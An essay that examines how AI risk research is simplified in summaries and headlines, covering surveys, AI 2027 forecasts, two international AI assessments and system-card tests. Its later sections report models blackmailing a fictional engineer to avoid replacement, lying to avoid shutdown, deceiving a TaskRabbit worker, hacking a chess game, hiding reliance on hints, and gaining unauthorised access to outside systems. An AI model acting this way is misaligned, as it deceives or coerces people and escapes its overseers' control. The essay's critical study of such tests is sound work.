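The three RAND publications addressed different questions, although someone who saw only the titles and headlines might conclude that RAND had changed its mind twice. The 2023 paper was about what models would write, the 2024 report compared plans made with models available in mid-2023, and Brent and McKelvey made an argument about newer models and the barriers to building a weapon. Their argument shows why "do not increase" was a poor summary, since people may go on quoting a sentence like that long after the models in question are obsolete. It doesn't show that the 2024 result was wrong for the models it tested.

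### One survey, several headlines

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, asked for predictions from about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2,778 responses. The news coverage came in January 2024, and a peer-reviewed journal published the paper in October 2025.

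Everyone was asked how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that someone eventually builds machines that outperform people at every task. Each person then received one of three further questions, chosen at random:

| Outcome in the question | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 5% | 38% |
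| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

All of these figures are correct, but they could lead to very different headlines. A journalist could write that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% or a 10% risk of catastrophe, or that half of researchers think the risk is at least one in ten. A journalist could also write an optimistic headline from the same survey, because 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

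A small shift in answers can double the median estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and people tend to answer in round numbers, so it jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. Between the second and third rows, that share rises by only four percentage points, from 47% to 51%.

The third row also describes a narrower event than the second, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The narrower event can't be more likely, yet it got the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts had noticed the same oddity a year earlier in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* Mentioning a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues warn that such effects of wording are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They cite a more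 extreme case, in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events.

#### What reporters and campaigners made of it

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of very widely spread answers as a view that researchers shared. It also left out disempowerment, which made the outcome sound worse than the one respondents were asked about. The story's first sentence put the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" at 5%, but the median for the question about control was 10%, so the story understated how likely respondents thought that outcome was.

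IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but it was a median. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 9%. The site also quoted the paper's statement that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10 percent chance". Elsewhere the paper describes the same shares as giving "at least" 10%. "At least" must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10%, the median for that question would have been above 10%.

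Some readers also take a median of 5% to mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster, a mistake AI Impacts corrects in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

Campaigners preferred to cite the question about control. Its median was 10% in 2022 too, so at least half of those who answered it gave 10% or more. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* describes how two campaigners reported this result. The technology critic Tristan Harris said on his website that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI". In Time, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that half gave AI at least that chance of causing extinction, without mentioning control. Both omitted disempowerment, which the question also covered, and both wrote about AI researchers in general when only 17% of those contacted had taken part.

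The rebuttal makes its own error by describing the response rate for the question about control as 4%, because only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted in 2022 answered it. The survey's designers had chosen at random who would see that question. A smaller random group makes the result less precise (for 162 people, "half" has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way), but it doesn't bias the result as people skipping the question would.

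#### The 85% who didn't answer

The response rate in 2023 was 15%, so Manski's method is useful here. If 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, they were about 6% of everyone contacted. If everyone who didn't answer would have done the same, the share would be 91%. Without some assumption about the people who didn't answer, the survey shows only that the share among those contacted was between 6% and 91%.

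In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts gives good reasons for a much narrower range. The invitation did not mention risk. About 95% of people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such AI gave the same median of 5%, so it is unlikely that the result came from worried people volunteering in large numbers.

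Some researchers declined the survey because of its content. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, said he read the questions and declined because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. The difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents wouldn't have to be enormous to move the median. On the first question, 58% of respondents gave an answer of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%. There is no sign of a gap that large, but the survey can't exclude one.

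Dietterich also doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and Grace and colleagues don't present the answers as reliable forecasts. The survey is much better evidence that many AI researchers are seriously concerned than that the risk is 5%. AI Impacts concedes that "extinction" is a misleading shorthand if many respondents were thinking of some other catastrophe.

Even the organisers of a survey can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the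 wording after critics pointed out the difference.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might surpass people in every field. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the team hadn't thought there were any good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

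A scenario has to put its events on specific dates, even if its writers are very unsure about them. In the story the decisive advances come in 2027, which the group considered the most likely year, or the mode of its forecast. The median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, can be a good deal later.

Suppose a forecaster gives an advance a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years or never. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. This forecaster could honestly write a story in which the advance arrives in 2027 while believing there was a 70% chance that it would come later or not at all.

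The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the writers' medians for AGI, by which they mean AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual work:

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, but it moved to 2028 before publication. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided the extra work wasn't worth it, and recorded the change in his median in a footnote.

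#### A revision becomes a retreat

The group released a new forecasting model in December 2025, and several newspapers reported that its leader had changed his mind. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc, a business magazine, wrote that an "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". But the group had not been confident about 2027, and it had forecast when AI would reach a given level of ability. Even in the darker of the scenario's two endings, humanity survives until 2030.

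According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output when every input is set to its median. The model's website showed results for Lifland's inputs by default, but the newspapers attributed them to Kokotajlo. Part of the apparent change therefore came from comparing different statistics and different people's forecasts.

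Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI became about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half, if a forecast that gives only a year is counted as the middle of that year. Both revisions are substantial, and the newspapers were right that both men now expected AGI later. But comparing Kokotajlo's 2027 with Lifland's 2035 makes the delay look like eight years, because it mixes two people's forecasts. An update later in 2026 moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

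The group is partly to blame. It put a year in the title, and it admits that it didn't report its old medians or new mode very prominently. It also conceded that a graph it posted on social media didn't closely represent a typical run of its earlier model. After the newspaper stories, it changed the website's default inputs to Kokotajlo's.

### Is a simple message sometimes justified?

The best argument for simplifying a report is that people may not read a hedged one, in which case they learn neither its findings nor its uncertainties. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks. A table of probabilities by year would probably have attracted a tiny fraction of that number.

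There is also a case for speaking before the evidence is strong. Governments have to decide whether to regulate a technology or let it develop, and Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, points out in the FAQ that any such decision already relies on somebody's guess about the future. A danger with only a 10% chance of being real can justify a warning if the damage would be large enough compared with the cost of prevention, as in the earlier example of the coastal town's flood barrier.

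This argument supports saying that there is a 10% chance and that the stakes are high, but not that the danger has been proven. Anyone who claims proof will lose credibility in the nine cases out of ten where nothing happens. People with reassuring messages simplify too. RAND's statement that chatbots "do not increase" the risk was as short and memorable as any warning.

It's also doubtful that the caveats have to be cut. RAND fitted the most important caveat into one sentence in October 2023. The trial of health press releases found no sign that adding a caveat reduced coverage, although most reporters left it out of their stories. The AI Futures Project could have put the two medians in the opening paragraph without changing its story or title. It has since added a paragraph on its uncertainty to the foreword.

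## How faithful are the summaries of international AI assessments?

Governments asked for the two main international assessments of AI, but they don't approve the text of either one. The experts who write the reports also control the summaries. Governments therefore don't bargain over the summaries or check them line by line, as they do with IPCC summaries.

### Who controls the text

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 writers sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil-society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. According to the front matter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated the panel's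 members, and the panel "provided technical feedback only". The writers used the comments they found appropriate and had full discretion over the content, for which Bengio has ultimate responsibility.

The report includes a one-page list of developments since the previous edition, a three-page executive summary, and boxes of key information that condense individual sections. The whole report has about 200 pages and 1,451 references, according to the British technology trade association techUK in *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026).

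The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works differently, because its report is written by its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and not as representatives of their governments. According to the UN transcript of the launch briefing, the journalist Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the members were appointed in February 2026 and wrote the report in about a month and a half. According to the report's disclaimer, "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

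The two assessments involve some of the same people. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the UN report cites repeatedly. Both summaries warn of an "evidence dilemma", meaning that governments must make decisions about AI before good evidence is available. Because of these ties, their agreement shouldn't count as two independent teams reaching the same conclusion.

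#### What this gains and loses

An AFP reporter at the briefing compared the panel to the IPCC and asked whether it should give governments advice. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science separate from policy. A second UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, deals with policy and first met in Geneva a few days after the launch.

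One benefit is speed. In early July the panel published figures from May, in a field where a year-old figure is often useless. The writers can also include findings that a powerful government might dislike. The UN summary states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that such concentration "could enable authoritarian capture". In 2014, IPCC delegates removed figures that grouped countries by income, so a sentence like that might not have passed line-by-line approval.

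When governments don't approve a summary's wording, the main loss is a check by readers with a reason to find fault. At the IPCC's 2023 meeting, delegates from France and India noticed places where the draft summary had departed from its sources. The advisory panel and other reviewers could do some of this checking for the International AI Safety Report, but the writers were free to ignore them. Governments are also less committed to sentences they never approved.

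The members still negotiate, even though no diplomats take part. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings took the most negotiation. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If so, the report may understate what many of its authors believe, and readers can't see which findings the members softened or dropped.

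Ressa also described the report as "the minimum we all agree on". That is stronger than the disclaimer, under which members aren't expected to agree with every point. A reporter who quoted Ressa accurately would still mislead readers about how much the panel agreed.

### "Backed by over 30 countries"

Publicity for the International AI Safety Report altered the description of governments' role through small changes in wording. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report issued the press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). techUK summarised the report the same day, and Fattahi (2026) summarised it for the think tank BISI a day later.

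| Text | Role of governments or their nominees |
|---|---|
| Front matter of the report | A panel of nominees "provided technical feedback only" |
| Press release, Office of the Chair | Backed by a panel "with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations" |
| techUK | "backed by more than 30 countries and organisations" |
| Fattahi | "backed by over 30 countries" |

The press release introduced the word "backed", though a panel that only gives feedback doesn't necessarily back the result. techUK then left out the panel, which made it seem that the countries themselves were the backers. Fattahi also left out the organisations, which makes the number doubtful, because the report lists 29 countries and the total passes 30 only with the EU, the OECD and the UN.

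A country could nominate a representative without agreeing to anything. Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, and the Australian government's page on the report says that independent experts wrote it. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual writer, or "any of the governments that have supported its development".

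The claim that governments backed the report has some basis. The disclaimer describes them as supporting its development, the UK paid for staff to help produce it, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. Bengio said after the release that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one, which suggests that countries could choose whether to lend their names. But "backed" can mean that a government helped to produce a report, wanted its name on it or agreed with its findings. Someone who reads "backed by over 30 countries" will probably assume that the governments agreed with the findings, though only their help in producing the report is well documented.

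The difference could matter in a parliamentary debate, where an opposition politician might argue that the government had accepted the report's findings on weak safeguards and was refusing to act on them. The minister could correctly reply that the government had only nominated a scientist to comment on a draft.

Summaries could have avoided shortening the phrase. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy kept the panel and its nominees in a sentence that was hardly longer, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* replaced "backed" with "supported", which is just as ambiguous.

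CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* made a different mistake, describing all of the 100-plus experts as "nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations", which implies that the independent writers were government nominees. The confusion is easy to make from the report's own text, because one page puts the writing team at over 30 people, while the introduction puts it at over 100 and includes the advisory panel, which gave only feedback. The UK government's page for the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), also counted the nominees among the experts who wrote it.

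The press release also changed a finding. The report's list of developments states that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The press release omits "reliably" and describes agents completing some tasks that would take "multiple hours". Both can be true, since an agent that nearly always succeeds at short tasks may sometimes succeed at long ones, but a reader of the press release would expect much more of AI agents than a reader of the report would.

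### The UN panel's summary and its body

The panel's executive summary condenses a body of about 35 pages. The summary's claim about self-driving laboratories turned a gain in data into a gain in discovery. Other sentences changed in different directions:

| Subject | Executive summary | Body | Change in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | AI "may allow novice private actors" to misuse biotechnology, among other things | Studies show AI lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" | Weaker claim, but caveat lost |
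| Jobs | AI can create jobs if there is investment, and risks displacing workers if there isn't | Research "does not allow a clear conclusion" | Stronger |
| Avoiding shutdown | AI broke safety instructions "in laboratory settings" | "AI models lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" | Weaker, because of an added caveat |
| Screening scientific literature | "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings" | "can cut" workloads by roughly 60% "in some settings" | Condition unchanged, certainty weaker |
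| Weekly users of conversational AI | "over a billion people" | No provider publishes a comparable total across services | Stronger |

#### Biological misuse

The biological example is hard to classify because the summary leaves out both the evidence and the doubt. In the main text, the panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using bioengineered agents. It adds that scientists don't know how large the risk is, or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic. The summary replaces all this with the word "may", in a sentence that lists biotechnology with fraud, disinformation and financial manipulation.

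A minister might suppose that the evidence was equally good for every item on this list. There are many documented cases of fraud with AI, whereas the concern about pandemics depends on what people might become able to do. The sentence is also an example of how the gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which draws attention to the possible harm rather than to the gap in the evidence.

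The UN panel's summary probably had room for the caveat. The International AI Safety Report's executive summary is no longer, and it gives biological and chemical risks their own paragraph. The report says there that developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons, and adds that it is still difficult to assess how far material barriers hold novices back.

#### Jobs

According to the UN summary, AI's effect on jobs depends on investment in skills, workflows and institutions. This may be right, but the body of the report lists labour-market effects among the gaps in the evidence. It cites one study in which employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The summary mentions neither result, so its readers don't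 learn that the findings conflict.

The summary supports the hopeful half of its claim with the statistic that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the jobs are in the United States. The change of year hardly matters, but without the country, a reader in Kenya or Indonesia would take the figure to be about the world. The panel warns in the body that evidence from rich countries may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

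#### Shutdown

The summary is more precise about shutdown than the body. The body describes deception by AI as "increasingly observed in practice" and cites lying and cheating to avoid shutdown as evidence, without specifying where this happened. The summary adds that researchers saw such behaviour in laboratories. The setting matters because a test can deliberately put a model in a situation that would rarely arise in ordinary use.

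Ressa kept the same condition when describing the finding to reporters. The summary still departs from the body of the report by adding this condition, but here it would be better to correct the body than the summary.

#### A billion users

The claim about weekly users is probably true, but the body text doesn't show how the panel arrived at it. According to a footnote, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT alone is approaching a billion weekly users, and several other companies report hundreds of millions. Adding these figures would count many people twice. If one service had 950 million users and another had 400 million (invented figures), the number of different people could be anywhere from 950 million, if everyone on the smaller service also used the larger one, to 1.35 billion, if nobody used both.

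The International AI Safety Report also gives inconsistent figures for how many people use AI. The press office chose the lower figure, from the report's list of developments, which states that "at least 700 million people" use leading systems weekly. The report's introduction states that almost a billion people use AI in their daily lives.

#### Deaths and proteins

The body of the report describes deaths linked to chatbots in two ways, and the summary is closer to the firmer one. The summary says that sycophantic AI, which agrees with users whether or not they are right, has been "linked to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths". One passage in the body also refers to documented cases of serious harm, including death, but another says that court cases "allege" that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal thoughts led to deaths. The deaths are not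 in doubt, but the lawsuits are about whether the chatbots helped cause them, which readers of the summary could easily miss.

Two examples of AI's benefits appear in the summary but not in the body of the report: more than 3 million researchers use the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. Both may well be correct, but the summary gives no source for them.

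A hand-picked comparison like this can show how summaries depart from their reports, but not how often. The UN summary has about 60 sentences, and those compared here cover contentious subjects or visibly differ in wording from the body of the report.

### Words for certainty and ways to check

Neither executive summary uses calibrated language. The International AI Safety Report's summary says that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but doesn't say what probability "likely" means. It also says it is "plausible" that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. "Plausible" could mean that the fast scenario has a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and someone planning a training programme for civil servants would want to know which.

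The UN panel doesn't define a scale in the body of its report either. Its summary says that AI "may" reach novices with malicious aims, that literature screening "may" have become faster and that inequality "may" get worse. The word covers a forecast, an uncertain measurement and a possible social effect, and readers have to guess how uncertain each one is. An official scale wouldn't remove the problem, since most people misread the IPCC's, but it would let readers look up what "may" is meant to convey.

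The summaries are also hard to check against the evidence. The body of the UN report has more than 380 numbered references, but the executive summary has none and doesn't give section numbers. A reader who wants to know more about shutdown has to guess that the relevant passage is in a section on measuring AI's capabilities. A passage on evaluation in the body also refers readers to the wrong section, 2.2, which is about the concentration of AI development in a few companies. The discussion of evaluation is in section 2.1.

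The International AI Safety Report's executive summary doesn't cite its chapters either, but it is easier to trace back to them. Its paragraphs on risks have the same titles as the sections they summarize and follow the same order. The introduction gives the section numbers, so a reader can get from the summary's paragraph on cyberattacks to section 2.1.3 fairly quickly.

### "Do not wait"

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the launch of the UN report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he told reporters that the co-chairs would go through the findings and then said, "let me draw a single lesson". The lesson was that the more AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome, so he told governments, "Do not wait."

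This is Guterres's own conclusion as a politician, and he presented it that way. It is consistent with the panel's findings but doesn't follow from them alone, because it also requires a judgment about whether acting too early or too late would be worse. The International AI Safety Report says that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and that waiting can leave society vulnerable. Ressa similarly said at the briefing that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. The UN summary mentions only the danger of acting too late. A government that feared bad rules more than late ones could accept every finding in the report and still reject Guterres's advice.

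UN News (2026) correctly attributed "do not wait" to Guterres but put it just after a list of the report's subjects, so someone skimming the story might take it for one of the findings. A headline such as "UN scientists tell governments not to wait" would depart from the report by attributing his words to the scientists.

Guterres also said, "We can no longer say we did not know." Ressa repeated the line with approval and said the world lost that excuse with the report. The line fits the findings on how quickly AI is improving much better than it fits the seven areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". Those areas include jobs, the environment and whether existing governance measures work.

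Ressa separated the two roles more clearly when asked what would happen if governments ignored the panel. Ressa said the public would have to be told, but began the answer with "This is me speaking not as a panel chair". A reporter who quoted the answer without that remark would present one member's opinion as the panel's.

### When reporters turn findings into advice

Both reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and reporters seem to find this unsatisfying. At the UN briefing, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to test new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work.

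The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, but some coverage presented it as if it did. The think tank IISD headlined its article *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* and wrote that the report "calls for" strengthening critical infrastructure, among other measures. The executive summary says only that measures to build resilience "include" these. China Daily and the Australian government's page both told readers that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

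The UN panel's co-chairs said it was not making recommendations, but its text makes that easy to misreport. In the body, the panel writes that AI agents represent a change that "demands action" and that "Legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers. A reporter who wrote that the panel had called for legal incentives would be describing its words fairly.

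The press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda went further in *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. It wrote that the panel had warned that the benefits of AI will not be shared equitably "unless governments invest" in infrastructure, skills and other areas. The executive summary says that AI "risks widening inequality" without such investments, so the story turned a risk into a certainty. The story also assigned the investment to governments, although the panel says in the body of the report that investment in infrastructure "need not be entirely public".

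IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) attributes to the panel the view that countries without scientific evidence to inform their policies will be at a greater disadvantage. The closest passage in the executive summary describes broader problems, which better evidence alone wouldn't solve. It says that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, and that computing power and data are concentrated where companies build AI.

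Headlines can also change readers' impressions through what they select. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* said that existing safety practices "are insufficient". The International AI Safety Report's summary says in the same sentence that technical safeguards are improving and that they have significant limitations. Milmo's (2026) Guardian article, *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’*, presented seven takeaways under a headline about two fairly familiar uses of AI. The report's executive summary has only one sentence on companion apps, which says that a small share of their users show patterns of increased loneliness. Neither headline is false, but heise online's makes the safeguards look worse than the summary does, and the Guardian's draws attention away from biological weapons and cyberattacks.

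The UN report's claim about computing power became broader in the executive summary and again at the briefing. The body of the report gives the United States 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. The executive summary drops "known" and refers to the top 500 AI supercomputers. At the briefing, a reporter from the Italian news agency ANSA said in a question that the two countries together control roughly 90% of "global AI computing power", and neither co-chair corrected this. If, hypothetically, the known clusters held only half of the world's AI computing power, the two countries' share of the total could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The reporter may not have been the first to treat the figures as global shares, because a caption in the body also gives the United States close to 75% of global capacity.

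## What happens to AI test results on the way to the headline?

Much of what the two international assessments report about AI's behaviour comes from tests of particular models. The companies that build the models run most of these tests and publish the results in system cards, which also describe each model's risks and safeguards and can be more than a hundred pages long. Reporters often have to turn a system card into a story within a day.

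Most of the results measure how often a model did something in a situation that researchers had built, which is different from how often it does so in ordinary use. The company writes both the system card and the accompanying announcement, and it chooses what to test, what to publish and what to put first. It also keeps some of the evidence private, usually because it thinks publication would help competitors.

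### What a high rate in a test means

Suppose that researchers build a scenario in which a model can get its way by threatening someone, and that it makes the threat in 80% of runs. Suppose also that people have a billion conversations a month with this model. (All these figures are invented.) The number of real threats depends on how often the circumstances of the test come up:

| How often the circumstances arise | Expected threats |
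|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million conversations | 80 a month |
| 1 in a billion conversations | about 10 a year |
| 1 in a trillion conversations | about 1 a century |

The test result is the same in every row. A headline saying the model "threatens people 80% of the time" would be wrong in every row, and in the first row it would also be badly wrong to dismiss the test as artificial.

A behaviour with a higher rate in tests isn't necessarily more common in real use, either. If the same model gave dangerous medical advice in 2% of the relevant tests, and one conversation in 10,000 involved the kind of medical question tested, it would give dangerous advice 2,000 times a month.

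The 80% result does disprove the belief that the model never makes threats. For that purpose, a handful of runs would have been enough, and the exact percentage hardly matters.

### Claude Opus 4 and the engineer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes one group of tests in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails given to the model implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of test runs even when the emails stated that the new system shared the model's values, and more often when they implied that the new system didn't.

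The condition, stated in the next paragraph, is that Anthropic designed the scenario to elicit blackmail by leaving the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly tended to plead its case by ethical means, such as emailing decision-makers.

News stories varied in how much of this they included. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) said in its text that the emails were fictional, and Fortune (2025) explained that the model had no ethical options. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the percentage in its headline. The Decoder's story described tests and simulated threats, but its URL read like a report of a real crime.

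| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| System card, Anthropic | "even if emails state that the replacement AI shares values", blackmail in "84% of rollouts" |
| Headline, Axios | "shows ability to deceive and blackmail" |
| Story, Fortune | "fictional and highly contrived" |
| Headline, PC Gamer | "will resort to blackmail in '84% of rollouts'" |
| Page address, The Decoder | "blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced" |

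Axios' headline is the most accurate of the three short versions, because a test like this can establish an "ability". "Will resort to" is a prediction about behaviour in general. Few readers of a gaming site would know that a rollout is a run of one particular test, so the quotation marks around "84% of rollouts" make the claim look careful without telling them much.

The system card also states that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84%, because the actions were rare across all the situations Anthropic tried but frequent in this one. A headline reporting that Anthropic had found blackmail to be rare would have been as selective as PC Gamer's, and would have left out that the final model took extreme actions more often than earlier ones.

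#### The early version

According to the second half of PC Gamer's headline, an independent researcher finds that the model "engages in strategic deception" more than any other leading model the researcher has studied. The finding came from Apollo Research, which Anthropic hired to test an early version of the model saved partway through training. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

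Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, and trained the model further before release. So the headline described the released product using a result from a version the public never used. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's evaluations for the final model. It based its belief that the model now behaved much like other models on its own tests of similar scenarios.

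Axios also made a precaution sound like a finding. It reported that Anthropic had classified the model as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses" significantly higher risk. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't determined whether the model had reached the threshold for Level 3 safeguards, and that it was applying them provisionally because it couldn't rule that out.

#### Was it only Claude?

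In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up covering 16 models. The software developer Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that the company emphasised that the problem wasn't unique to its own models. Readers of the May headlines had no way to know this. They had learned about blackmail because Anthropic tested for it and published the result, while Fortune pointed out that some of Anthropic's leading competitors had launched models without a full safety report. Coverage of this kind can make a company look more dangerous than its competitors because it is more open about its tests.

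### Do people read too much into such tests?

Two months after the release, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised the whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compare it to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, collected striking anecdotes and didn't count how often the signs meant nothing. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of a chimp called Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

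Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, risk repeating these mistakes. Researchers write a scenario in which the model can reach a goal only by acting unethically, then report that it did so. Summerfield and colleagues argue that such a result shows that a model can produce harmful behaviour but is weak evidence of its tendency to do so, because it might have behaved differently in a less contrived setting. They also object to words such as "pretending", and compare a model to an actor playing a character who locks up dissidents.

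Summerfield and colleagues' best example of drift is an older one, from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4. The card described the model deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, by posing as a blind person who needed help with a test meant to keep out bots. The story later appeared in the *New York Times*. Summerfield and colleagues say accounts of it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself.

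Some exaggeration starts in the research papers, as it does in medicine. In one study of AI models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers reported that models "often" hacked the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept the word "often" for one model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but another did so in 8%. The study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves.

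The critics also make an error, in the opposite direction. They describe an experiment in which models received a hint about the right answer, and report that the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of the cases where they relied on it. A few pages later, they give 20–30% as the share of cases in which the models failed to mention it. If the first version is right, the second understates the omissions by more than half.

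#### The case for existence proofs

People usually defend such a test as an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Summerfield and colleagues quote one research team that used this term for its own single example, but reply that such disclaimers don't stop others from citing the work as firmer evidence than it is. That is a fair complaint about how people use the results, but it doesn't make the tests less useful.

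Rare behaviour is very hard to find by watching ordinary use. If a behaviour occurs once in 10 million conversations, researchers would need to read about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. They can find the same behaviour in an afternoon by building a scenario to elicit it. A developer can also use the scenario to test whether a fix lowers the rate, which is a legitimate use of a figure like 84%.

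The comparison with an actor also has a limit, because a model with a working email account could send a real threat to a real person while playing a part.

#### When the test reached real people

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests that year. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

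How common these incidents look depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found the first three among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during such a test, or about one in 47,000. After a fourth turned up, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mostly because the larger search added other kinds of transcripts, many from situations where nothing similar could have gone wrong. Neither rate gives the chance that a model would break into a real system if it had the opportunity.

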